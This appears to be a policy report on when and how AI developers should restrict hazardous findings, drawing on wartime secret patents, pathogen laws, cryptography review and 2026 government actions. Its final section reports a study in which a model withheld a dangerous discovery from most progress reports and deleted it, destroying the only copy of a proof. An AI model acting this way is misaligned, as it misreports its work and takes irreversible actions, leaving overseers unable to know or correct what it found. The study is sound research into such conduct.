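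Copied details are the best evidence of a leak. If an outsider's test questions have the same typing errors or arbitrary numbers as the developer's, they probably came from the developer's file. A different method or dated records of failed attempts suggest independent work. Matching findings alone are weak evidence of a leak, because two competent teams should get the same answer to the same question.

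### Which parts of an AI finding are most exposed

The parts of a finding get out in different ways, so they need different protection.

| Part | Likely routes | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or score | Conversation; outsiders testing a released model | A statement prepared in advance |
| Threat model | Briefings and approved readers | Generic examples, and separate briefings for each group |
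| Elicitation method | Departing staff, approved readers and rediscovery | Better safeguards on affected models |
| Test set and marking scheme | Misplaced files, theft and training data | Replacement questions stored separately |
| Harmful transcripts | Theft, including from logs and backups | Deleting copies that nobody needs |

A score is almost impossible to keep secret for long once many people know it, because an employee can repeat "58% against 31%" from memory. The most widely repeated result of the substation study was also a single number, nine. The developer should therefore restrict a score only while it fixes the problem or warns the people at risk, and should expect to discuss the score publicly soon afterwards.

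A test set is too long to repeat from memory, so file security helps much more than it does for a finding short enough to remember. But a test set can also get into a model's training data, a route that the older regimes did not have to consider. This can happen if someone posts the questions on a public website, or if a tester sends them to another company's model and that company trains on its users' messages. Training on the questions spoils the test even if no person reads them. A model that has learned the marking scheme may also become better at correcting beginners' mistakes, which is the ability the test was supposed to measure.

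Developers can put a unique string of characters in every test file so that other companies can recognise the file and exclude it from their training data. This helps only if the string stays with the questions and the companies check for it. Contracts should also bar model providers from training on the questions that testers send them.

To check for contamination, the developer can write new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly but only 55 of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

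√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 6.4 points

The 25-point gap is almost four times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new questions could still be harder than the developer intended, and experts should compare the two sets before anyone blames a leak. If the old questions have leaked, the developer should stop using them, because it can't remove them from a trained model.

### The first days after a leak

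In the first few hours, the finding's named owner should work out which parts are exposed, save the access records, and remove any public copy the developer controls. The printing office was right to take the nuclear list down before deciding whether to do so permanently. The removal should cover only the affected files, whereas NASA closed its entire public server of technical reports in 2013.

The owner also has to find the other copies. The commission in the substation case eventually did this well, with a team that searched for relevant documents, logged them and moved them to a locked room. But it acted only after the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General issued its *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014) in April, about two months after the first press reports. Copies can also leave with former staff. In a 2015 follow-up, the Inspector General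 found that the former chairman might still have had documents on personal devices.

Anyone speaking for the developer should avoid confirming technical details. When DeVolpi and colleagues reviewed Morland's draft, they could not tell how close his diagrams were to a real weapon. The government then sued to stop publication, and its own statements indicated that his design was substantially correct. A group of scientists complained to a senator that outsiders could not have learned this from unclassified sources. A developer can say it is investigating a possible disclosure without saying which pages are genuine. It should be more open with regulators, who need to know whether the danger is real.

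Within a day or two, the developer should warn the people who can reduce the harm. If a jailbreak has leaked, that includes the engineers responsible for the model's safeguards and other companies whose models may have the same weakness. If the leaked finding describes an attack on water utilities, the utilities need to know what to defend against, even if some were not approved readers.

The developer should then decide again whether to restrict the finding. Under the earlier break-even rule, publication would have done 3 units of harm a month and brought defenders 1 unit of benefit. If attackers already have the leaked file, publishing it might add only 0.5 units of harm, so withholding it would do more harm than good. If the file was online for ten minutes with no recorded downloads, the harm from publication is still close to 3, and the restriction should stay. The developer may also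 be able to publish advice for defenders without the rest of the file.

Finding the source is less urgent than any of this, but it should start while the records are fresh. The Government Printing Office's inspector general reported learning of the nuclear list from a news briefing on 3 June and opening an investigation by 10 that morning. The investigator should be independent of the team that lost the file and, before accusing anyone, should consider whether someone else made the same finding independently.

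## What restriction costs research and defence

Restricting a finding can cause losses even if the finding never leaks, because the people shut out might have built on it, corrected it or used it to protect someone. Restriction can also have a chilling effect, where people drop or avoid lawful and useful work. Both losses are hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that scientists never wrote. The best evidence comes from World War II, when the US government made thousands of inventions secret and then released nearly all of them on a single day.

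### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office stopped examining the application, and the inventor could not appeal. From 1941, anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted almost all of them on 30 November 1945.

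Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) matches archival lists of the orders to nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. It leaves out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945.

He first examined how the orders affected the companies that received them. For each company and field of technology, he calculated the share of wartime applications that the office had made secret, then compared the company's patenting before and after the war. Every company in the comparison had received at least one order in that field. After allowing for pre-war differences, a company whose applications in a field were all made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a company with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60.

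Small companies suffered most. The gap in 1946–50 was 67 points among companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war. It was 40 points among companies without a contract from the government's wartime research office, and Gross found no clear effect among those with one.

The effect on later inventors was harder to measure because officials chose important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents therefore eventually attracted more citations than ordinary ones, even though secrecy may have held them back. Gross got around this by using application dates, since secrecy delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years but barely delayed one filed in 1945. If secrecy suppressed later work, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents of the same age and type.

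Patent secrecy reduced later work on the secret inventions, at least among inventors without a government research contract. Compared with ordinary patents, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later. After that the gap faded, so inventors had lost several years of work on the ideas but had not lost them permanently.

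Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained about 10% of the words from ordinary patents, but almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The secrecy orders achieved their purpose. New technical terms from secret patents hardly appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped.

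The study has several weaknesses. It counts patents, so a company that kept inventing but stopped applying for patents would appear to have stopped inventing. The Patent Office did not print citations on patents until 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing. The fields with the most secrecy orders were also growing quickly before and after the war. Gross acknowledges that the total loss to American invention may have been limited.

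The results for later inventors are more relevant to AI than those for companies. A secrecy order took away a company's right to a patent as well as its right to discuss the invention, and the loss of the patent alone might lead a company to abandon a field. A developer that restricts a capability finding doesn't take anyone's property.

The study found no effect among government contractors, which is mildly encouraging for controlled distribution. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy partners, especially military suppliers, and this may have kept work going. However, they also had the government as a customer, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

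### Research on dangerous pathogens after 2001

After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress passed two laws that restricted dangerous pathogens rather than papers about them. The laws barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing pathogens on a government list. Laboratories that held these pathogens had to register with the government and submit their staff for security checks.

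*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs in the scientific literature that the laws had harmed research on anthrax and Ebola. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover, for comparison. After 2002, more people published on anthrax and Ebola, and more organisations worked together. The researchers had expected the work to shrink into a few large institutions.

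The cost of each paper rose sharply, however. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports the figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the laws) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the uncovered organism also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure gives a rough correction:

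anthrax: 5.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.7 times
Ebola: 2.3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.5 times

Even the corrected figures probably overstate what the laws did. Morse, a government scientist who helped design an earlier version of the rules, points out that the study did not account for the kind of research being funded. Experiments on monkeys in a high-containment laboratory cost far more than work on bacterial genes. Funding also surged after the attacks, and researchers may spend much of a sudden increase before the resulting papers appear.

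The field's growth doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because the new money could have hidden one. Dias and colleagues found that authors left anthrax and Ebola research faster than before, but not *Klebsiella* research. American and foreign scientists also collaborated less on anthrax research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The possession rules should hardly have affected that work, so some researchers may have been avoiding a subject that merely looked risky.

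Researchers surveyed about the rules had mixed views. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these organisms, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### Contract clauses that universities refused

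A restriction can also stop research before it begins, if the funder writes it into the contract and the university won't sign. Two American university associations asked 20 universities to record every clause in federally funded awards that restricted publication, foreign staff or access to results. The universities kept records for about six months in 2003–04 and again in the second half of 2007. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* covers the first period, and COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) covers the second.

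| Outcome | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| University negotiated different wording | 60 | 84 |
| University accepted the clause as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Still unresolved | 23 | 42 |
| **Total clauses** | **138** | **180** |

Of the clauses settled by the end of each survey, universities negotiated different wording for 52% in the first and 61% in the second. They refused the award in 13% of cases in the first survey and 12% in the second.

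The most common clause, from the Department of Defense, bars the contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the project without a contracting officer's written approval. Most universities that received the clause got it from a company that had it in its own defence contract. Companies passed it on even when the university's part was fundamental research, which NSDD-189 was supposed to keep open.

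A university that accepts such a clause may lose the export exemption for open research as well as the right to publish freely. The H5N1 redactions also put that exemption at risk. Without it, the university may need a licence before its foreign students can work on the project. This is why universities fought over wording that a company might sign without much thought.

In the first survey, universities recorded negotiation times for 74 clauses, of which 55 took more than a month and three took more than six months. The average in 2007 was 67 days. In one case a university and its industrial partner spent seven months agreeing on publication terms for a multimillion-dollar project, and then the Department of Defense told the partner that no foreign nationals could take part. Delays like this can hold up a graduate student's thesis or cause the student to lose a job.

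These counts usefully record what happened to each clause, but they are weak evidence of how much research the country lost. The associations were campaigning against the clauses and did not report how many awards arrived without one. A university that refused an award may have assigned the same people to other work. The rise from 138 to 180 is also weak evidence of a trend, because it came almost entirely from types of clause that the first survey had barely recorded, and the second survey used a better reporting system. In 2007 the University of Maryland alone reported 33 of the 180.

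The Department of Defense told its officials in June 2008 not to restrict contracted fundamental research without approval from senior leaders. In March 2026, however, Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* warned university lawyers that recent government actions suggested a narrower exemption for projects with higher security risks.

### Sudden withdrawals

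Restrictions are especially disruptive when they come after people have made plans. In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a conference in San Diego whose subjects included laser communications. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Commerce Department sent the society a telegram the night before the conference opened, warning that some talks might break export rules. The Department of Defense then had scores of unclassified papers withdrawn.

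Accounts differ on the number. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a newspaper report from the time by Ackland and Atlas, gave more than 90 of about 500. A later National Academies list gives 100 of 700, and AIP's magazine, *Physics Today*, gave nearly 150.

At the last minute, officials ordered one speaker, University of Massachusetts physicist Hajime Sakai, not to present two papers. He told Ackland and Atlas that everything in them was either in the open literature or came from his own experiment. AIP later reported that many of the withdrawn papers would probably appear in the published proceedings. If so, the department prevented attendees from discussing the papers in person but did not stop the information from spreading.

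The incident made organisers less confident of approval. The Optical Society of America was planning a New Orleans meeting with three unclassified talks on military uses of optical fibres, and after San Diego its executive director thought the chances of approval were "vanishingly small". The National Academies list also includes two conferences and two short courses in 1983 and 1984 that excluded foreigners or admitted only US citizens. But the list begins with San Diego, so it can't show whether such exclusions had become more common.

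NASA's closure of its public report server in March 2013 was much broader. Frank Wolf, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that funded the agency, was worried about a Chinese researcher at one of its centres. He asked NASA to take down its public technical databases until somebody had checked every document for export-controlled information. NASA took the whole server offline, including decades-old reports on wings and wind tunnels. It reopened the server that spring, but many reports stayed unavailable for longer.

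Engineers and students could still find some of the reports in libraries or on other websites, and there is no good estimate of how much work the closure disrupted. NASA had to choose between leaving everything up and taking everything down because it couldn't tell quickly which reports it had already reviewed. An AI developer would avoid that choice by recording a tier and an owner for each file.

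### How restriction protects mistakes

In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism had produced what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. In tests on mice, none of the antitoxins they tried neutralised it. Because there seemed to be no treatment, they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, which they would normally have published.

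In June 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. Existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it completely, as did the combined products doctors already used.

For 20 months, the published record listed the toxin as untreatable, although a treatment was already available. The sequence was withheld because of the claim that no antitoxin worked, and its absence made that claim harder to check. Anyone with the sequence could have seen that part of the toxin closely resembled type A and guessed which antitoxin to try.

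Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon believed, and it caused only part of the delay. Other laboratories also needed the bacteria, and the new tests would have taken time anyway. The mistake led to no known deaths, but in an outbreak, doctors might have doubted a treatment that worked, and health agencies might have spent money developing one they didn't need.

A simple calculation shows why a small readership is bad at finding mistakes. Suppose that each qualified reader has a 5% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them notices is

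5 vetted readers: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%
100 public readers: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Readers often share assumptions, so their chances of finding an error are not independent. However, a paid reviewer with the full data may be far more likely to find one than a casual reader. If five such reviewers each had an independent 40% chance, at least one would find the error 92% of the time. A developer can therefore make up for some of the lost readers by choosing reviewers who will try to prove the finding wrong and giving them what they need to do it.

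### Whether these losses are an argument against restriction

The government intended some of these losses, so not every missing citation should count as a cost. If German engineers couldn't build on an American radar patent, the secrecy order had worked. But Gross measured citations in American patents, so much of the missing work probably belonged to inventors the government had no wish to stop. Similarly, the pathogen law was meant to keep criminals away from anthrax, not to make a vaccine researcher's work several times as expensive.

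Selection affects each kind of evidence differently. Gross's results would be misleading if officials had become more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better inventions, but he found little sign of this. Among the applications that officials considered, the share they made secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which fits a looser standard at least as well as a stricter one. The university surveys may miss clauses that a university accepted without seeing a problem. The individual cases of San Diego, NASA and the botulinum toxin are the least representative. They became well known because something went wrong, so they leave out restrictions that caused no trouble.

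Defenders of restriction can also reply that the harms it prevents leave no record. Morse cites a review of incidents between 2004 and 2010 that found no reported thefts of the listed pathogens. Only one of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it by accident. This might mean that the laws worked, or that hardly anyone was trying to steal pathogens from laboratories. There are no comparable figures from before the laws.

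This reply is correct, but it does not settle whether a particular restriction is worthwhile. Research that nobody did also leaves no record, as does an attack that succeeded because a defender had not heard of the danger.

The evidence suggests that restrictions rarely ended a field of research. More often they delayed work, made it more expensive, or pushed out people without the money or official connections to cope.

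### What carries over to AI safety research

AI safety research depends heavily on outsiders being able to repeat tests, and they most often need the elicitation details to do so. Suppose that a university group repeats the invented uplift study and finds that novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, whereas the company had reported 58% against 31%. Without the company's prompts and tools, the group can't tell whether the company made a mistake or its own testers failed to bring out the model's ability. A regulator would be left with two conflicting results and no good way to choose between them. The NeurIPS proposal for reproducibility standards is meant to prevent this.

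The botulinum mistake exaggerated a danger, which could have wasted money and attention. An AI developer has more reason to understate a danger, and that mistake could put a dangerous model on sale. This strengthens the case for letting outside reviewers see the evidence behind a reassuring claim.

Defenders and researchers need different information. If a model finds a new way to attack water utilities, the utilities' engineers need to know which equipment is vulnerable, but they don't need the prompts that elicited it. A university group checking the result needs the prompts but could test them on a simulated plant. A developer that withholds the whole report from both groups loses the benefits of both defence and replication, usually unnecessarily.

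Restriction is likely to harm small groups most, as the secrecy orders did. A large developer has the staff and computers to repeat a rival's restricted experiment, but a graduate student doesn't and may choose another thesis topic. Independent evaluators are also in a weaker position than the universities in the surveys. All but one of the universities in the first survey had a formal policy against publication restrictions, and they could look for another sponsor. An evaluator that wants to test a model before its release can deal only with the company that made it.

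Evaluators could strengthen their position by adopting a common policy. Some universities persuaded the Department of Defense to replace its approval clause with 30 days to review and comment. The AAU/COGR Task Force recommended that any such clause set a precise deadline and restrict what the reviewer may look for, such as classified or clearly identified confidential information. An evaluator's contract could similarly give the developer 30 days to identify hazardous details and confidential business information, and let the evaluator publish everything else.

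There is little direct evidence that AI researchers are dropping work because of restrictions. The company reports and benchmarks described earlier show that developers and evaluators withhold details, sometimes a great many, but not that anyone has abandoned a project as a result. The pause in some cryptography work in December 2026 is an example from a neighbouring field, but it is too recent to show lasting effects.

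The evidence from universities in general is not much better. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Naomi Schrag of Columbia University said she had heard anecdotes of researchers avoiding certain subjects to escape extra scrutiny. Theresa Mayer of Carnegie Mellon University said that security reviews caused "extreme anxiety", especially among international researchers. She also warned that some departures blamed on security policy might be ordinary career moves. Participants had no agreed way to measure the effects, and their discussion covered research security across all of science.

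AI evaluators could collect better evidence cheaply by copying the university surveys and correcting their main flaw. For six months, perhaps 20 evaluators and academic groups would record every proposed contract with a developer, including those with no restrictions, so that readers could calculate a rate. For each restriction, they would note what it covered, how many days the negotiation took and whether the work went ahead. They should also record which projects they dropped before asking for access, and why, because a chilling effect would appear there first. They could publish the totals without naming developers or describing any dangerous findings.

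## Who may restrict a finding and when the restriction ends

The losses from a restriction grow with time, so it matters who imposed it and who can lift it. A developer may restrict a finding by its own choice or because of a contract, a voluntary review it agreed to, or a law.

| Source of authority | Whom it binds | Who can end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The people and companies that signed it | The parties, or a date written into the contract |
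| Voluntary review | Anyone who agrees to take part | The author, by publishing anyway |
| Export or secrecy law | Anyone the country's courts can reach | Officials, judges or the legislature |
| The developer's own choice | The developer's staff | The developer |

### How far a contract reaches

A contract can let an organization review what its signatories write before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, but in 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take his profits, because he had broken his promise to submit the manuscript. An AI developer could write a similar promise into its contracts with staff and evaluators, although the court relied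 partly on the special trust between an intelligence officer and the agency.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it can't stop an outsider who reaches the same result from disclosing it. The law also limits what a contract can forbid. Under California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, large developers can't use contracts to stop staff who manage serious safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

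### The 1981 review of cryptography papers

The best precedent for voluntary review comes from cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little competition from universities until the 1970s, when academics began publishing strong codes of their own. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms-export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was trying to patent. It withdrew the order after he and his university protested.

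The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a less confrontational arrangement. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, who recommended voluntary review in February 1981. Authors would send the agency a manuscript at about the time they sent it to colleagues or a journal. The agency would reply promptly, identify any passage it objected to and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An advisory committee that included outsiders could hear disputes, but the author could publish regardless of the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage the field and leave civilian data less well protected.

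Researchers sent the agency dozens of papers in the first few years, and it asked for changes to only a handful. Researchers who expected an objection could withhold their papers, so the low rate of objections doesn't show that the field was producing little of concern.

The review faded without being formally abolished, because the field grew, much of the growth was abroad, and authors shared drafts long before the NSA could read them. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. But reviewers already had copies, and one copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it on an internet discussion forum.

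A similar review might be easier to run in AI, because only a few companies can build the most capable models and they could all agree to it in one meeting. It would work for about as long as no one else could make the discoveries.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act, which made the Nth Country physicists' own ideas secret as soon as they had them, is at the other extreme. Its category of "restricted data" covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have removed the information from the category. The government reads the Act as also applying to a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home from library books.

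The government tested this doctrine against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. When a copy of Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article reached the Department of Energy, officials offered to help rewrite it without the restricted parts. The editors refused. On 9 March, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and later that month he extended the ban until a full trial.

Warren accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by helping it avoid dead ends. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse.

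The ban lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been studying the same subject. The letter contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The appeal court never ruled, so it remains unclear whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress information that a citizen worked out from public sources.

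A "born secret" law for AI would take the decision to restrict a finding away from developers with a commercial interest in it. But Congress could define nuclear weapons fairly precisely, and few private citizens in 1946 were producing information about them, whereas anyone with a chatbot can produce a dangerous capability finding by typing a prompt. A broad law would turn careless users into offenders and restrict harmless results about the same subject, as the critical technologies lists threatened to do.

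### Export law

Export law covers more subjects than the Atomic Energy Act, but it is difficult to apply to published research. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish the code for an encryption program. He sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court decided the case. Officials who used export law to suppress an AI paper would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge, though their legal position is stronger when they control access to a model.

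An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the action more mildly, as a directive asking Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities.

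OpenAI cooperated with the government without being compelled. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), the company wrote that it was limiting the first release to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

The government has said little about how it makes these decisions. In August the White House announced its framework for evaluating advanced models but did not publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord relies on internal controls and independent audits, according to *White House, major AI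 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

These measures concerned models and safety practices more than reports, but they affect how voluntary a company's compliance is when officials ask it to keep a finding quiet. After the action against Anthropic, a company has reason to think it could lose access to its own market if it refuses. A cryptographer who ignored the NSA's suggestions in 1981 risked much less.

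### What developers may leave out of their safety reports

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For each redaction, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

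New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows redactions on similar grounds. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union relies on a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. Signatories promise the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

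The European regulator reads more than the public does. The public is entitled to more in California than in Europe, but developers there don't have to send a regulator the uncut framework, although they do send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A better rule would give the regulator the full copy, as in Europe, and make developers publish their reasons for the cuts, as in California. Neither system makes the developer set a date for restoring what it cut. California requires developers to store the full version for five years, so the cuts could be restored, but nobody has to look at the full version during that time.

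### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 the NSA again asked researchers to hold back work on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

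The public first heard from the government. On 2 December the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They already faced a deadline of 1 January under the agency's existing standard (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA attributed part of the urgency to AI companies' recent discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not identify those systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

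The same day, the NSA and two other federal offices said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade. Anthropic had published its papers on lattice cryptography two days earlier, and many readers could not tell whether the warning was about those papers.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. His agency had learned of it through classified channels, and he referred questions about its origin and the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals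 to be able to exploit the discovery.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was less guarded. In a post that Tsai quotes, he confirmed that somebody had briefed his company, said he could not give all the details, and told readers to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. This may not have revealed much, because those are the two main systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace.

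Investors had to guess how serious the problem was. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum 15%. On 5 December the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that nobody needed to hoard food. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies that they had committed in the September accord to act responsibly.

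The companies said in their statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did not mention a pause in their research. Reuters reported one the next day, in a story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one of them, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering three lasting measures:

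- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not comment.

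### For and against the NSA's proposals

The case for withholding the attacks themselves is strong. Banks, governments and messaging services use the affected cryptography, and adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Defenders also lose less than usual from the secrecy, because they can move to the new standards without knowing how the attacks work. Under the break-even rule, h is therefore large and b is fairly small. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which would be a natural time for officials to reconsider the restriction. Publishing the method could still do some harm then, because it could expose messages recorded before the change.

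In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said government officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also doubts the agency's motives, since it both breaks codes to gather intelligence and protects American systems. Wheatley quotes his complaint that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. Seeing research before others do could give the agency time to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it.

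Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. A pause in research stops the attempts that build this trust as well as the dangerous ones.

Clearances would cause another problem. AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and one of the Reuters sources said some might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The flu researchers in 2012 faced the same difficulty, because many of the people best placed to use the findings were foreigners.

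Foreign competition weakens the case for secrecy less than Soghoian suggests, because a few months' delay is useful if defenders are upgrading during that time. Foreign competition is a much better objection to a permanent clearance system, which would keep burdening American researchers after foreign researchers had caught up. The government could defend keeping the existing attacks secret until most important systems have been upgraded. It has offered no public argument for requiring clearances across the whole field, and it should at least say which results it considers sensitive and for how long.

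It could also have handled the warning better. An agreed statement on 2 December could have said that the weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards, and that bank accounts were safe. Officials and companies published all of this within three days, so secrecy was not the reason for leaving it out.

### When an AI agent withholds the finding itself

Contracts, reviews and laws all depend on a person knowing about the finding. As AI agents take over more research, an agent may be the first to decide whether to report a result. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what several models would do in that position.

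Each model received a prompt that described it as an autonomous research agent that had already verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. In this scenario, the only message the model could send was a required progress report, and such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt presented one main finding and two or three routine ones from mathematics, biology or physics, and did not label the main finding as dangerous. One version described a fast method for factoring large numbers and left the model to notice that it would break much of today's encryption.

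GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs, it also deleted the result without reporting it. In one mathematics run, the agent destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only those. The other models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and reported every deletion.

The scenario encouraged the models to withhold information. Their only channel often leaked, so leaving out the method could be a sensible precaution. Because no human could repeat the discovery, there was also no reason to expect that somebody else would soon publish it. The percentages don't show how often an agent in an ordinary laboratory would hide a result.

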